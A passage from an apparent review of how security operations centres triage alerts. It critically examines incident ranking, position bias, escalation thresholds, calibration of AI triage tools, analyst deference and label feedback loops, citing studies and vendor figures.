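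To test the ranking, Freitas and colleagues asked security researchers to review the full queues of 1,000 customer organisations and choose the 20 incidents in each that analysts should look at first. The researchers could not see the software's scores or any of the competing rankings. The main measure was precision in the top ten, the share of a method's first ten incidents that were also in the researchers' first ten.

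| Order of the queue | Precision in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Random | 9.5% |
| Time | 13.7% |
| Number of alerts | 46.7% |
| Highest severity | 52.1% |
| Standard BM25 | 78.6% |
| BM25 with the three-component limit | 79.3% |
| Full formula, including priors | 92.8% |

An analyst who opened the first ten incidents would find about nine of the ten that the experts chose if the queue was sorted by the full formula, five if it was sorted by severity and one or two if it was sorted by time. The figure for random order implies that a typical queue held roughly 100 incidents, so the first ten were only about a tenth of it.

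Adding the priors to the limited version raises precision by more than 13 percentage points. Some of that gain may reflect a shared outlook, because security researchers both set the priors and chose the reference incidents. The customers' own analysts might have chosen differently. The comparison measures agreement about urgency, not whether the incidents turned out to be attacks.

The result is also sensitive to *k*₁. Raising *k*₁ from 1.5 to 2 increased precision from 78.4% to 91.3% on 261 separate queues the team used to choose the settings. The team tried no value above 2, so the best setting may be higher. Freitas and colleagues warn that other security products may need different values.

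Outsiders can check part of this work. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas, Gharib and colleagues, 2024) introduced GUIDE, a public dataset of one million incidents with customers' verdicts. The verdicts record what each incident turned out to be, but not whether anyone should have opened it before the others. The 2026 team added the experts' top 20 incidents for each of 499 organisations, giving 9,980 incidents with priority labels.

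On those labels, the version without priors reached a precision of 98.9%, compared with 28.1% for ranking by number of alerts and 7.7% for ranking by time. Freitas and colleagues caution against comparing this result with the live results, because GUIDE is an older snapshot from before customers connected so many outside products. The priors are secret, so nobody outside Microsoft can test the part of the ranking that contains the most human judgement.

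### What analysts did with the ranked queue

Defender sorts the queue by this score unless the analyst chooses another order. Freitas and colleagues examined 354,403 sessions at 4,266 organisations, leaving out very short queues and sessions that the analyst abandoned almost at once. Analysts kept the default order in 97.4% of these sessions.

The measure counts a session as keeping the default order unless the analyst explicitly re-sorted the queue. According to Microsoft's documentation, analysts can also filter the queue, search for an incident by its number, or bookmark a view such as "incidents assigned to me". Someone who ignored the top rows and searched for an incident that a colleague had just phoned about would therefore still count as keeping the order. Freitas and colleagues also don't report how often analysts re-sorted the queue under the previous default. If analysts also left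 that order alone in 97% of sessions, we can learn little about the new ranking from the new figure.

Another set of logs records which alerts analysts opened. For each organisation and day, the team took the incidents that scored at least 80 or had high severity, and compared the ranking's top ten with the top ten by severity. They measured interaction by whether an analyst opened the details of an alert in the incident. Across 473,000 of these daily queues, interaction was 5.8% higher for the ranking's top ten.

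The two lists agreed on about eight places in ten. Where they differed, analysts were 56.3% more likely to interact with the incidents on the ranking's list, and they viewed alert details 262% more often. The second difference may be partly due to incident size, because the formula adds up evidence across an incident. The incidents it ranks highly therefore probably contain more alerts, which gives analysts more pages to open.

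Defender previously set priorities using severity, tags and attack techniques, according to an updated version of the announcement by Gharib, Freitas and Magenheim. The comparison with severity order alone therefore does not measure the improvement on the old queue.

The team also surveyed 17 customers, who rated the feature 4.47 out of 5 for working as expected and 4.12 for overall satisfaction. Ten said the scores reflected priority, six said they partially did and one said they did not. All 17 said the displayed factors helped them understand the scores. Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may be biased because respondents chose to take part. Seven of the 17 had at least some reservations about the scores, so people who leave the order unchanged do not necessarily agree with it.

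### Position bias

The trouble with the 56.3% figure is that the ranking also decided where the incidents appeared. Its own choices were in the first ten rows, while those that only severity order would have chosen were further down. People tend to click on what is near the top of a list, an effect called position bias. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, express it for search results as a product of two probabilities. For a SOC, it becomes

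chance of opening = chance of being looked at × apparent relevance,

where apparent relevance is the chance that an analyst who has looked at an incident's row decides to open it.

If analysts look at 90% of the incidents in row 1 but only 10% of those in row 30, an incident in row 1 with an apparent relevance of 0.3 gets opened 27% of the time, and one in row 30 with an apparent relevance of 0.9 gets opened 9% of the time. The first would look three times as interesting in the logs, although it is a third as interesting. Joachims and colleagues correct for this by dividing the open rate by the chance that the incident was looked at, which recovers 0.3 and 0.9. They also stress that a missing click does not show that an item is irrelevant, since the user may never have seen it.

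Position on the screen could by itself produce Microsoft's result. As a hypothetical example, if analysts looked at 75% of the incidents in the first ten rows and 48% of those further down, and every incident was equally worth opening, interaction would be 56% higher in the first ten. The ranking may well have picked better incidents, but Freitas and colleagues say that the logs don't separate the effect of which incidents were chosen from the effect of where they appeared.

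A high rank can also make an incident seem more relevant. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) describes trust bias, in which people perceive the top results as relevant even if the displayed information suggests otherwise. Defender adds a red label to its highest scores, so an analyst may open a top incident because it is red. Dividing by the chance that an incident was looked at does not correct for this, because the analyst did look at it and the ranking influenced her judgement.

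Web search is a poor guide to the size of these effects. *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (2010) found that position bias varies with the kind of information people want. Someone looking up a train time stops at the first good answer, but an analyst is supposed to continue to the next incident. Defender's summary pane has arrows for moving to the next incident in the queue, which make it easy to work straight down the list.

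### The incidents nobody opens

Position bias is most extreme when a team runs out of time. Suppose a SOC has 200 incidents in its queue each day and can investigate 40. If analysts work down the list, nobody judges the bottom 160. This cutoff depends on staff hours, whereas a deliberately set threshold would reflect the consequences of mistakes.

Now imagine two SOCs, one with a good ranking and one with a poor one:

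| | Good ranking | Poor ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the queue | 200 | 200 |
| Real attacks among them | 8 | 20 |
| Real attacks in the top 40, which analysts find | 8 | 8 |
| Real attacks in the other 160 | 0 | 12 |

Analysts at each SOC investigated 40 incidents and reached the same verdicts, confirming eight attacks. Every known attack was near the top of the queue, so a manager at the second SOC could conclude from these records that the ranking had worked perfectly.

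A better statistical method cannot recover the missing verdicts. The correction that Joachims and colleagues use divides by each alert's chance of being looked at, which is zero for the bottom 160. *Unifying Online and Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2020) calls this item-selection bias and distinguishes it from ordinary position bias, because some methods can correct for position bias only where item-selection bias is absent. *Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2020) makes the stronger claim that, in theory, no method that learns from clicks can be unbiased if users never examine some positions.

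The example is plausible. Freitas and Gharib (2026), in *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot*, cite internal Microsoft figures of up to 232 incidents a day at an organisation, 51% of which nobody ever resolves. Analysts may have opened some of these unresolved incidents, so the figure does not show how far down the queue they get. In Defender, an incident can also disappear from view without a verdict, because the queue by default shows only incidents created in the past week.

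Ndichu and colleagues define an uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision. The same rate for incidents would be 80% in both invented SOCs. The researchers also recommend testing a ranking at the number of cases that analysts can handle in a day. If a team handles 40, the order within the first 40 affects only how soon someone opens an incident, but nobody opens the incidents below row 40. Microsoft's tests stop at the top 20, so they would not measure how well the ranking performs at that cutoff of 40.

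Automated investigation may not make up for analysts overlooking incidents with low priority scores, because the same score helps direct it. Freitas and Gharib describe an agent that searches for attack activity that the original alerts missed. The agent uses priority, among other criteria, to choose which incidents to investigate, and the score also limits how many investigative tasks it can carry out on each.

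The agent raised new alerts in about 15% of the incidents it investigated, and customers judged 80.1% of the 1,088 alerts they graded to be correct. Some incidents that had received attention evidently still contained undiscovered activity. These figures don't cover incidents that the agent never selected. If a new alert joins the original incident, the software will also rescore that incident, which could move it further up the queue even though it has already had attention.

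This limits what careful analysts can achieve. Even if an analyst examines each of the 40 incidents with an open mind, searches the logs herself and writes her own verdicts, the ranking has still determined which incidents get a verdict.

### Testing with a different order

A SOC can separate the effect of position from that of relevance by showing similar incidents in different rows. In a hypothetical queue, stolen-password incidents always appear in row 1, where analysts open 60% of them, and malware incidents always appear in row 2, where analysts open 30%. Analysts may look at row 2 half as often, or they may find malware incidents half as interesting, and more logs from the same arrangement can't show which. If the SOC swaps the two types and analysts then open 30% of the stolen-password incidents, position explains the difference, whereas if they still open 60%, relevance does.

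In *Identifiability Matters*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this. They represent each position as a point and connect two points whenever the same kind of item has appeared in both positions. If the chance of an item being opened is the chance of it being looked at multiplied by its relevance, logs can reveal the items' relative relevance if, and only if, all the points form one connected network. If the network is in separate pieces, swapping a few items between positions can join them.

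A SOC would not want to shuffle its whole queue, because a random order would put urgent incidents at the bottom. It could swap neighbours with similar scores instead. These swaps are also cheap in data. In Chen and colleagues' formula, the number of observations that a comparison needs is proportional to

1/*c*₁ + 1/*c*₂ − 2,

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the chances that analysts open the item in each of the two positions. With chances of 40% and 20% the result is 5.5, but with 40% and 1% it is 100.5, or 18 times as much data.

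Old logs may already contain some of the variation. *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (2018) compares logs from several past rankings that put similar items in different positions. Microsoft could try this with logs from before and after it introduced the new order. The analysis would have to allow for other changes, such as new detection rules or a busier team.

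To isolate trust bias, the experimenter would need to show the score to some analysts and hide it from others, keeping the same incident in the same row. Changing the order would not be enough, because an incident that scores 95 would still have its red label in row 20. If the analysts who see the score open the incident more often, the score is affecting their judgement of it. Comparing the two groups' verdicts would show whether the score still influences them after they open it.

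### Satisfaction, deference or inertia

None of this explains why analysts kept the default order in 97.4% of sessions. They may have considered the ranking and judged it good (satisfaction), trusted the software without checking it (deference), or never thought about the order or bothered to change it (inertia).

Economists faced a similar puzzle over why people stay with Google. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment to separate the effects of switching effort, beliefs about quality, and inattention. The participants were 2,354 desktop users in the United States, according to an article in ProMarket.

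When the researchers required Google users to choose a search engine, Bing's market share rose by only 1.1 percentage points, which suggests that the effort of switching mattered little. They also paid some users to try Bing for two weeks, and 58% switched for $10, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The published summary of *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* reports that 33% of those who accepted preferred to stay with Bing after the trial, and that users' opinion of its quality had improved. When the researchers changed the default to Bing for another group, many never changed it back, which is consistent with inattention.

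People had therefore kept Google for several reasons, and some had underestimated an alternative they had not tried. Unlike people browsing at home, analysts have training and are sometimes told to follow the ranked order. But a SOC could still borrow the method by having analysts work with another order for two weeks and then asking which they prefer.

To separate deference from inertia, an experimenter could change the order to a noticeably worse one and vary whether the screen calls it "recommended". The incidents should be old ones in a training copy of the queue. In their pure forms, the three explanations predict different behaviour:

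| Why the analyst kept the original order | Worse order, labelled "recommended" | Worse order, no label |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Changes it | Changes it |
| Deference | Keeps it | Returns to the recommended order |
| Inertia | Keeps it | Keeps it |

Analysts will not fit neatly into one row, because someone may inspect the order carefully at the start of a shift and stop noticing it six hours later. Even so, if many analysts kept the worse order, it would be hard to keep interpreting the 97.4% as approval.

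### Sampling from the bottom

The incidents below the cut need a different test, because no one can know what they contain until analysts investigate some of them. In the SOC with 200 incidents, analysts could take four at random each day from the bottom 160, which would add a tenth to their workload. They should investigate these as thoroughly as the top 40, preferably without seeing the score, since a low score might persuade them that there is nothing to find.

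Over 30 days, the analysts would examine 120 low-ranked incidents, each representing 40. With the poor ranking, 12 of the 160 low-ranked incidents each day are attacks, so the sample would contain about nine. Multiplying nine by 40 gives 360 missed attacks in the month, or 12 a day, which matches the true number. With the good ranking, the analysts would find none.

Even if the sample contained no attacks, there could still be some among the low-ranked incidents. By a common rule of thumb, if a random sample of *n* cases contains no attacks, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. For 120 incidents that is 2.5%, which would still allow four missed attacks a day. Showing that fewer than one low-ranked incident in 10,000 is an attack would take a sample of about 30,000 with no attacks in it. One SOC checking four incidents a day would need more than 20 years to reach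 that number, whereas 100 similar SOCs that pooled their results would need 75 days.

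## Models and simulations: confidence scores and the threshold for escalation

Analysts working through a ranked queue stop when they run out of time. With confidence scores, someone can instead set an escalation threshold, and the software closes, or recommends closing, every alert that scores below it. Much of the research on these thresholds uses formulas and simulations. These can show what follows from a set of assumptions, but any analysts in them behave as the researchers specified.

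### Where the threshold should be

Suppose the software gives the 02:47 incident a probability *p* of being an attack. A miss costs *M* and a false alarm costs *F*, which is mostly a colleague's wasted time. On average, closing the incident costs *pM* and escalating it costs (1 − *p*)*F*. The analyst should therefore escalate when

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*,

which is the same as

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

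The right-hand side is the threshold, *t*. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, *t* is 1/11, or about 0.09, so an incident that is 90% likely to be harmless is still worth escalating.

The formula also works backwards. Any threshold implies a ratio of costs, *M*/*F* = (1 − *t*)/*t*.

| Threshold | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 |
| 0.09 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
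| 0.7 | 0.43 |

A SOC that escalates only alerts scoring above 0.7 is acting as though a wasted investigation were more than twice as bad as a missed attack, which probably nobody there believes. A threshold of 0.5 or 0.7 seems natural if one asks only whether the alert is an attack. An alert that scores 0.1 probably isn't one, but it may still be worth 20 minutes of checking.

Many thresholds are set on scores that are not probabilities. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a triage system in which several language-model agents each run a different kind of check. One check treats a cloud sign-in as actionable if its risk score is above 1,000 and there has been recent activity. Another looks for sign-ins more than 500 miles apart in an impossibly short time. The system escalates if any check calls for it. That rule favours false alarms over misses, which is right if misses do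 much more harm, but nobody can tell how much more harm a threshold of 1,000 assumes without counting how many alerts at that score were attacks.

The ratio of ten is only an illustration, and many SOCs would set it much higher. In the earlier example, 99 of 10,098 alerts were real. A SOC that knew nothing more about any of them should close them all at a ratio of 10 and escalate them all once the ratio passed 101, which would be more than any team could handle. The formula treats each alert separately and assumes an analyst is always free to take it. In a busy SOC, a false alarm also keeps the analyst from whatever they would have found in the same time, so the threshold should rise with the workload.

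Tsegai and colleagues point out that triage has to limit both missed attacks and needless escalations, and that existing automated approaches have not reliably done so. Moving the escalation threshold reduces one only by increasing the other, so reducing both requires better evidence about each alert.

### What a miscalibrated score does

The rule assumes that *p* is a real probability. Suppose each false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and each missed attack as a loss of 10. If a tool scores 100 alerts at 0.05 but 20 of them are attacks, the rule closes them all, for a loss of 200, when escalating them would have meant a loss of 80. If the tool scores 100 alerts at 0.20 but only five are attacks, the rule escalates them all, for a loss of 95, when closing them would have meant a loss of 50. Understating the risk does more damage in this example because a miss counts ten times as much as a false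 alarm.

Errors far from the threshold do not affect the decision to escalate. An alert that scores 0.95 when it should score 0.8 gets escalated either way, although the inflated score may mislead the analyst who reads it. Scores can also be perfectly calibrated and useless for choosing between alerts, as they would be if a tool gave every one of the 10,098 alerts a score of 0.0098.

Engineers usually correct a model's confidence scores after training. They take alerts already known to be malicious or benign, check how often alerts with similar raw scores proved malicious, and fit a curve that converts raw scores into probabilities. This calibration normally keeps the alerts in the same order, so it uncovers no new attacks, but the SOC can use it to find the raw score that corresponds to a 0.09 probability that an alert is malicious.

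The correction also depends on the mix of alerts. If half of the test alerts were attacks and a pattern had a well-calibrated score of 0.5, the same pattern should score about 0.01 in a queue where 1% of alerts are attacks. An analyst using a threshold of 0.09 would escalate the alert at the first score but not at the second.

### Calibration on real detections

*Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly a carefully chosen cut-off can become unreliable. The team, from the security company CrowdStrike, trained a language model on 388,336 Windows detections that people had labelled malicious or benign. The model writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, which undermines the usual measure of confidence, the probability it assigns to the word "malicious" or "benign". Once it has written that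 the evidence points to an attack, it is almost certain to answer "malicious", whether or not the reasoning was sound.

The team therefore trained a second model to read the detection, the reasoning and the verdict, and to estimate the chance that the verdict was right. Without that training, the model gave nearly every verdict a confidence of about 0.73, so the team could not use its scores to tell which alerts were safe to close.

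Analysts told Khanna and colleagues they would be comfortable with automatic closure if 98% of the closed detections were benign. The chosen cut-off achieved 98% on two weeks of validation data but only 90.8% on the following week's data, so 9.2% of the closures would have been attacks instead of 2%. If one missed attack counts as ten false alarms, closing 1,000 detections at the 98% standard is equivalent to 200 false alarms, compared with 980 for escalating them all. At 90.8%, closing them is equivalent to 920 false alarms and escalating them produces 908. Automatic closure therefore lost its advantage within about a week, at least for the closures as a group. A stricter cut-off could restore some of it, and the researchers recommend continued monitoring and periodic recalibration.

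The 9.2% also depends on the share of detections that are malicious. The paper's accuracy figures imply that roughly 60% of the test detections were malicious, far more than in most queues, and that the system would have closed about 4% of those. If it performed equally well where only 1% of detections were malicious, fewer than one closure in 1,000 would be an attack.

A simpler model that gave a verdict without reasoning lost less precision, falling only from 98.9% to 98.3%, but it closed 21.8% of the benign detections, compared with 64.8% for the new system. CrowdStrike's summary of the research, *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage*, presents this 43-percentage-point gain as a comparison at 98% precision on the test data. The paper reports 90.8% precision for the new system on that data, so some of the extra closures came from a laxer standard.

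Khanna and colleagues also asked general-purpose models to label 1,000 of the detections benign or malicious, without giving a probability. Of the detections that Claude Opus 4.6 labelled benign, 46% were malicious. A model used this way still has a threshold between the two labels, but nobody has set it by weighing missed attacks against false alarms.

### Three screens and no analysts

In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (January 2026), Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated what might happen if a SOC showed analysts the cost-based threshold on screen. They treated each record in UNSW-NB15, a public set of labelled network traffic, as one alert. Two standard classifiers, a logistic regression and a random forest, supplied the scores.

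The simulation compares three interfaces. The baseline shows only the predicted label, and the simulated analyst escalates at a raw score of 0.5 or more. The "misaligned" interface shows an uncalibrated confidence score, and the analyst escalates at 0.7. The "aligned" interface shows a calibrated score, a level of uncertainty and a recommendation based on a cost ratio of ten, and the analyst escalates at 0.0909.

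| Classifier | Interface | Missed attacks | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Baseline | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Misaligned | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Aligned | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Baseline | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Misaligned | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Aligned | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

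The aligned interface cuts the cost about sixfold for one classifier and fifteenfold for the other, compared with the baseline. But the code represents the interfaces only as three numbers. One of them, 0.7, represents the assumption that people who see an uncalibrated score will trust it too much and escalate less. Real analysts might do that, escalate more, or ignore the score.

Part of the result also follows from how the simulation was set up. Chowdhury and Tanvir count each miss as ten false alarms, then compare a threshold derived from that ratio with two that ignore it. They found the same pattern at ratios from 5 to 20, as expected from the formula if the scores are reasonably well calibrated. The simulation also gives an idea of how much a badly placed threshold can raise the weighted error count on this dataset.

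Only the logistic regression results support the case against misaligned confidence. With the random forest, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 added only 109 misses and removed 4,353 false alarms, so the "misaligned" interface had a slightly lower error cost than the baseline. The study also doesn't separate the effects of calibration and the lower threshold. For the logistic regression, calibration keeps the alerts in the same order, so a suitably low threshold on the raw scores would have produced the same decisions.

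The aligned interface includes a safety rule that escalates highly uncertain alerts even if they fall below the threshold. Chowdhury and Tanvir define high uncertainty as a calibrated score between 0.45 and 0.55. Every such alert is already far above the threshold of 0.0909, so the rule has no effect. To serve its purpose, it would have to cover scores just under the threshold.

The alert stream also differs from a SOC's. The logistic regression missed 32,490 attacks under the misaligned rule, so the stream must contain at least that many. Under the aligned rule it therefore caught at least 30,204 attacks and raised 20,396 false alarms, so at least about three in five escalations were real. That share is much higher than analysts would see at Yang and colleagues' supercomputing centre.

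The paper also describes a study with people, which is best treated as a plan. Chowdhury and Tanvir write that they recruited 25 stand-in analysts from Ontario Tech University and hired 15 practitioners from industry, all of whom triage the same alerts with each interface in turn. But they also say that limited resources and the need for ethics approval have put the study off to future work, and they report no results from it.

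In the proposed study, only the aligned interface gives a recommendation. If participants do better with it, they may have understood the calibrated score or simply followed the advice. A fourth group, given the calibrated score but no recommendation, would help show whether participants were making their own decisions or confirming the system's.

### How many alerts should people review?

The threshold formula takes the analyst's review for granted. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, allow for analysts who make mistakes. In their model, published in September 2026, three detectors together catch 98.4% of attacks and wrongly flag 14.3% of harmless events. Analysts review a random share *r* of the flagged events. They recognise 90% of the real attacks they review and wrongly uphold 5% of the false alarms. The software acts on everything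 they do not review as though it were an attack. The results are

detection = 0.984 × (0.9*r* + 1 − *r*)

false alarms = 0.143 × (0.05*r* + 1 − *r*).

When the analysts review all alerts instead of 12% of them, the probability of a false alarm falls from 0.126 to 0.007. Detection also falls, from 0.971 to 0.885, because the analysts now dismiss a tenth of all the attacks the detectors caught.

Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that the best amount of review is somewhere between none and all, but their formulas do not support this. Missed attacks and false alarms both change linearly with the amount of review, *r*, so any weighted sum of the two is lowest at either no review or full review. At the paper's attack rate of 2%, full review misses about 20 more attacks per 10,000 events than no review but avoids about 1,331 false alarms. Full review is better unless a missed attack is more than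 about 68 times as bad as a false alarm. If only one event in 10,000 were an attack, that threshold would be about 14,000.

A real SOC could still have a best point in the middle. Analysts who review more may tire and make more mistakes, which would make the lines curve, and their time costs money. Aljumaily and colleagues suggest adding fatigue to the model and acknowledge that they have not tested the model on data from a real SOC.

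The result depends above all on what happens to unreviewed alerts. If the software acts on them, perhaps by locking an account, all an analyst can do is veto. She can never add a detection, so human review has to lower the detection rate unless she is perfect. In a SOC where nothing happens until someone opens the alert, the same numbers give the opposite result:

| | Analysts review 12% | Analysts review all |
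|---|---|---|
| Software acts on the rest: detection | 0.971 | 0.885 |
| Software acts on the rest: false alarms | 0.126 | 0.007 |
| Nobody acts on the rest: detection | 0.106 | 0.885 |
| Nobody acts on the rest: false alarms | 0.001 | 0.007 |

The paper's finding is therefore about automatic response and does not justify reviewing fewer of the alerts that would otherwise sit in a queue.

Aljumaily and colleagues expect that reviewing the highest-scoring alerts first would generally do better than the random choice in their model. That should hold if the scores are informative, but *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity language model, reports a case where they were not. In a replay of 1.59 million recorded alerts, analysts with time to review about a quarter of the alert groups would have seen only 6.0% of the groups with an attack-event label if they had followed the model's ranking.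 Picking groups at random would have found roughly 25%, and sorting them by the number of alerts found 42.4%. The model had little information beyond alert signatures and rough counts, so the test doesn't show how well ranking would work with fuller evidence.

### When human and machine make the same mistakes

The capacity model assumes that the analyst recognises 90% of flagged attacks, regardless of what the software has told her or how well the attack is disguised. Aljumaily and colleagues admit that their detectors may not be independent, since an attacker who evades one may be well placed to evade the next. The analyst may not be independent of the detectors either, since an attack that evades some of them may also be harder for her to recognise.

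Consider a different arrangement, in which an attack gets through only if both the software and the analyst miss it, and each misses 10%. The chance that both miss is

0.01 + 0.09ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, 1% of attacks get through. At a correlation of 0.5 it is 5.5%, and at 1 it is 10%, so the second reader has added nothing.

Several things could raise the correlation. The analyst and the software may rely on the same logs, and if those logs lack the connection to the unknown address, neither will find it. An intruder who uses a real administrator's account during the usual backup window is hard for anyone to spot. These causes would remain even if the analyst never saw the software's verdict. If she sees the verdict before judging the alert herself, she may also adopt its mistake, and measuring how often this happens requires experiments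 with people.

Deference also changes the results of the capacity model. An analyst who upheld every flag would leave detection at 0.984 and false alarms at 0.143, the same as if she had reviewed nothing, yet her detection rate would look better than a careful colleague's.

### Software that copies analysts' decisions

Automatic closure means that some alerts get no second reader. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, present a system that learns which alerts to close from how analysts handled earlier ones. According to *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025), AACT replicates analysts' triage decisions in real time, dismissing clearly benign alerts and prioritising critical ones. Ndichu and colleagues count it among the few approaches deployed in a real SOC, since much of the other work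 they review was tested only in simulation.

Wei and colleagues cite AACT among the systems reported to reduce workload meaningfully with few false negatives. They caution that purely statistical models need a large, up-to-date history of decisions and can be brittle when a new pattern appears.

The method is attractive because a SOC has plenty of past decisions to learn from. But software that learns from closed tickets treats them all alike, whether the analyst found the change ticket for the backup or had 19 seconds to decide and a long queue.

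If the software is judged against analysts' decisions, a false negative is an alert that it closed and an analyst would have escalated. When both would have closed an alert about a real attack, the result counts as a success, so a low rate of false negatives does not show that few attacks were missed. Copying analysts can make triage faster and more consistent, and it may remove the slips of a tired individual, but it will also repeat any mistake that most of the team makes.

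### What a 99.7% agreement rate means

In August 2026 Stellar Cyber, a security software company, announced that its automatic triage had reached the same verdict as human analysts 99.7% of the time. The figure comes from 124 days of customer trials covering 138,475 alerts. The company called the study independent but did not name an outside party that had carried it out. The findings draw on end-of-trial reports that customers submitted, according to the announcement in Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber’s Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time*.

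The published numbers are inconsistent. Stellar Cyber stated that the software closed 64% of the 138,475 alerts as false positives, which would be about 88,600. Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* (2026) gives 8,047 closures and 1,875 escalations, and describes the closures as 64% of the verdicts issued. That implies about 12,600 verdicts, or one for every eleven alerts. One verdict may often have covered a group of alerts, but it is still unclear how many human judgements the 99.7% is based on.

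Agreement, like accuracy, can be high simply because most alerts are benign. If the figure in Rapid7's *InsightIDR AI Alert Triage Automatically Classifies Alerts with 99.93% Benign Alert Accuracy* (2025) is the share of benign alerts that the tool labels benign, a tool that called everything benign would score 100%. Stellar Cyber's verdicts were more evenly spread, with 64% closed, 15% escalated and 21% marked as informational. Two judges who assigned verdicts at random in those proportions would agree only about 48% of the time, so chance does not explain the 99.7% agreement.

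Deference might. Stellar Cyber's *Alert Auto Triage*, the product's manual, explains that the software classifies alerts before the analyst reviews them. She can then confirm the verdict or override it by choosing another from a list. The company recommends giving priority to alerts marked as true positives or inconclusive, so an analyst who follows that advice will look at the closures last. (Elsewhere the manual does advise reviewing false positives regularly.)

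If the trials worked in the same way, the 99.7% has the same weakness as a count of overrides, and very different levels of accuracy would fit it. If the analyst works out a share *E* of the verdicts herself and accepts the software's verdict otherwise, and the software's accuracy is *a*,

agreement = 1 − *E*(1 − *a*).

| Share of verdicts the analyst works out herself | Software accuracy that gives 99.7% agreement |
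|---|---|
| 100% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 97% |
| 3% | 90% |
| 1% | 70% |

In the second row, about 377 of the 12,600 verdicts would be wrong. Analysts would overrule 38 of them, and the records would count the other 339 as agreement between analyst and software. The software may be right 99.7% of the time, but a 99.7% agreement rate is not enough to show that.

The rate also combines two kinds of disagreement, over attacks that the software would have dismissed and over harmless alerts that it would have escalated. If all 38 overruled verdicts were missed attacks, they would matter ten times as much as 38 needless escalations, using the ratio above.

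A SOC could get better evidence by taking a random sample of alerts, including ones the software has closed, and hiding the software's verdicts until analysts have recorded their own. The analysts and the software might still agree because both missed the same thing, but the analysts could not have copied the software's verdicts.

Lisa Liu, a communications manager at Stellar Cyber, told Help Net Security that the human review step was "the playbook for the foreseeable future", since one missed call could grow into a disaster. This precaution is reasonable if reviewers have time to reach their own verdicts.

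### How confirmed verdicts become training labels

Analysts' responses also shape the software's later verdicts. When an analyst overrides a verdict, Stellar Cyber adjusts the criteria the software applies to similar alerts in future. The software also uses earlier verdicts as evidence when it assesses a new alert. The company says it does not use case data to train its models, so analysts influence later verdicts through these criteria and checks.

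Elastic, another security software company, has a similar arrangement in its own SOC. Before its agents judge an alert, they read the reasons recorded for closing cases under the same detection rule over the past 30 days. Analysts now clear most alerts with a single click. Elastic reports that 92% of the agents' verdicts are correct, up from 60%. It credits the improvement to this kind of context, since the model did not change. Past closures can contain local knowledge that a rule lacks, such as that an administrator runs a backup each month. But if an analyst closed an earlier case with one click, the software may have supplied the recorded reason.

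A simple model shows how a mistake could sustain itself. Suppose that half of the alerts of a certain kind are attacks, but the software recommends closing them all. Analysts investigate one in ten, classify those correctly, and close the rest as recommended. Of 1,000 such alerts, 500 are attacks, but analysts find only 50, and the records label the other 950 alerts benign. Software that learns from these records will give this kind of alert a score of 0.05, which is below the threshold of 0.09, and will keep recommending closure.

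A calibration check against the SOC's own records would show no error, because exactly 5% of the alerts scored 0.05 are labelled "malicious". But those labels only reflect what analysts recorded, and the true probability is ten times as high. If the software closes such alerts automatically and nobody reviews them, the score will fall to zero.

The loop can also correct itself. If analysts investigated one in five of these alerts instead of one in ten, 10% would be recorded as malicious and the score would rise above 0.09, so the software would start to recommend escalation. Analysts would then investigate more of the alerts, and the score would move towards 0.5. This is possible because the threshold is low. With a threshold of 0.5, the score would still be too low, at 0.495, even if analysts investigated 99% of the alerts.

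To guard against the loop, a SOC would need to record how each label was produced and separate the verdicts analysts reached on their own from those they merely confirmed. It could then check calibration using only the independent verdicts, as long as they were a random sample. The sample need not always be large. In this example, ten blind investigations of alerts that the software had scored at 0.05 would find about five attacks.

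## Tests of systems: software that assembles the story of an attack

Unlike a confidence score, a causal story explains an attack by linking events into a sequence of causes and effects, such as a stolen password, then a script, then missing files. Researchers usually test the software that assembles these stories by staging attacks, recording the logs and comparing the software's account with what they know happened. These tests can measure whether a story is accurate, but most involve no analysts, so they can't measure how strongly a story influences the person who reads it.

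### From log records to a graph

Operating systems can record each time a program starts another program, reads or writes a file, or opens a network connection. A provenance graph links these records. Its points are programs, files and connections, and each arrow is a recorded event, such as "the browser wrote this file". Starting from an alert, an analyst can follow the arrows backwards to see what led to it and forwards to see what resulted.

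In *NODOZE*, Hassan, Guo and colleagues (2019) staged an attack in which a front-desk worker downloads malware disguised as a PDF reader. The malware connects to other computers and starts encrypting their files. When the worker's computer slows down, the worker calls technical support, and a technician runs a diagnostic tool that sends a report to another machine. The detection software raised one alert about the malware and another about the diagnostic tool. The alerts looked much the same because each concerned a program making an unusual connection to a machine inside the company. However, the first traces back to a malicious website and the second to the company's own software store.

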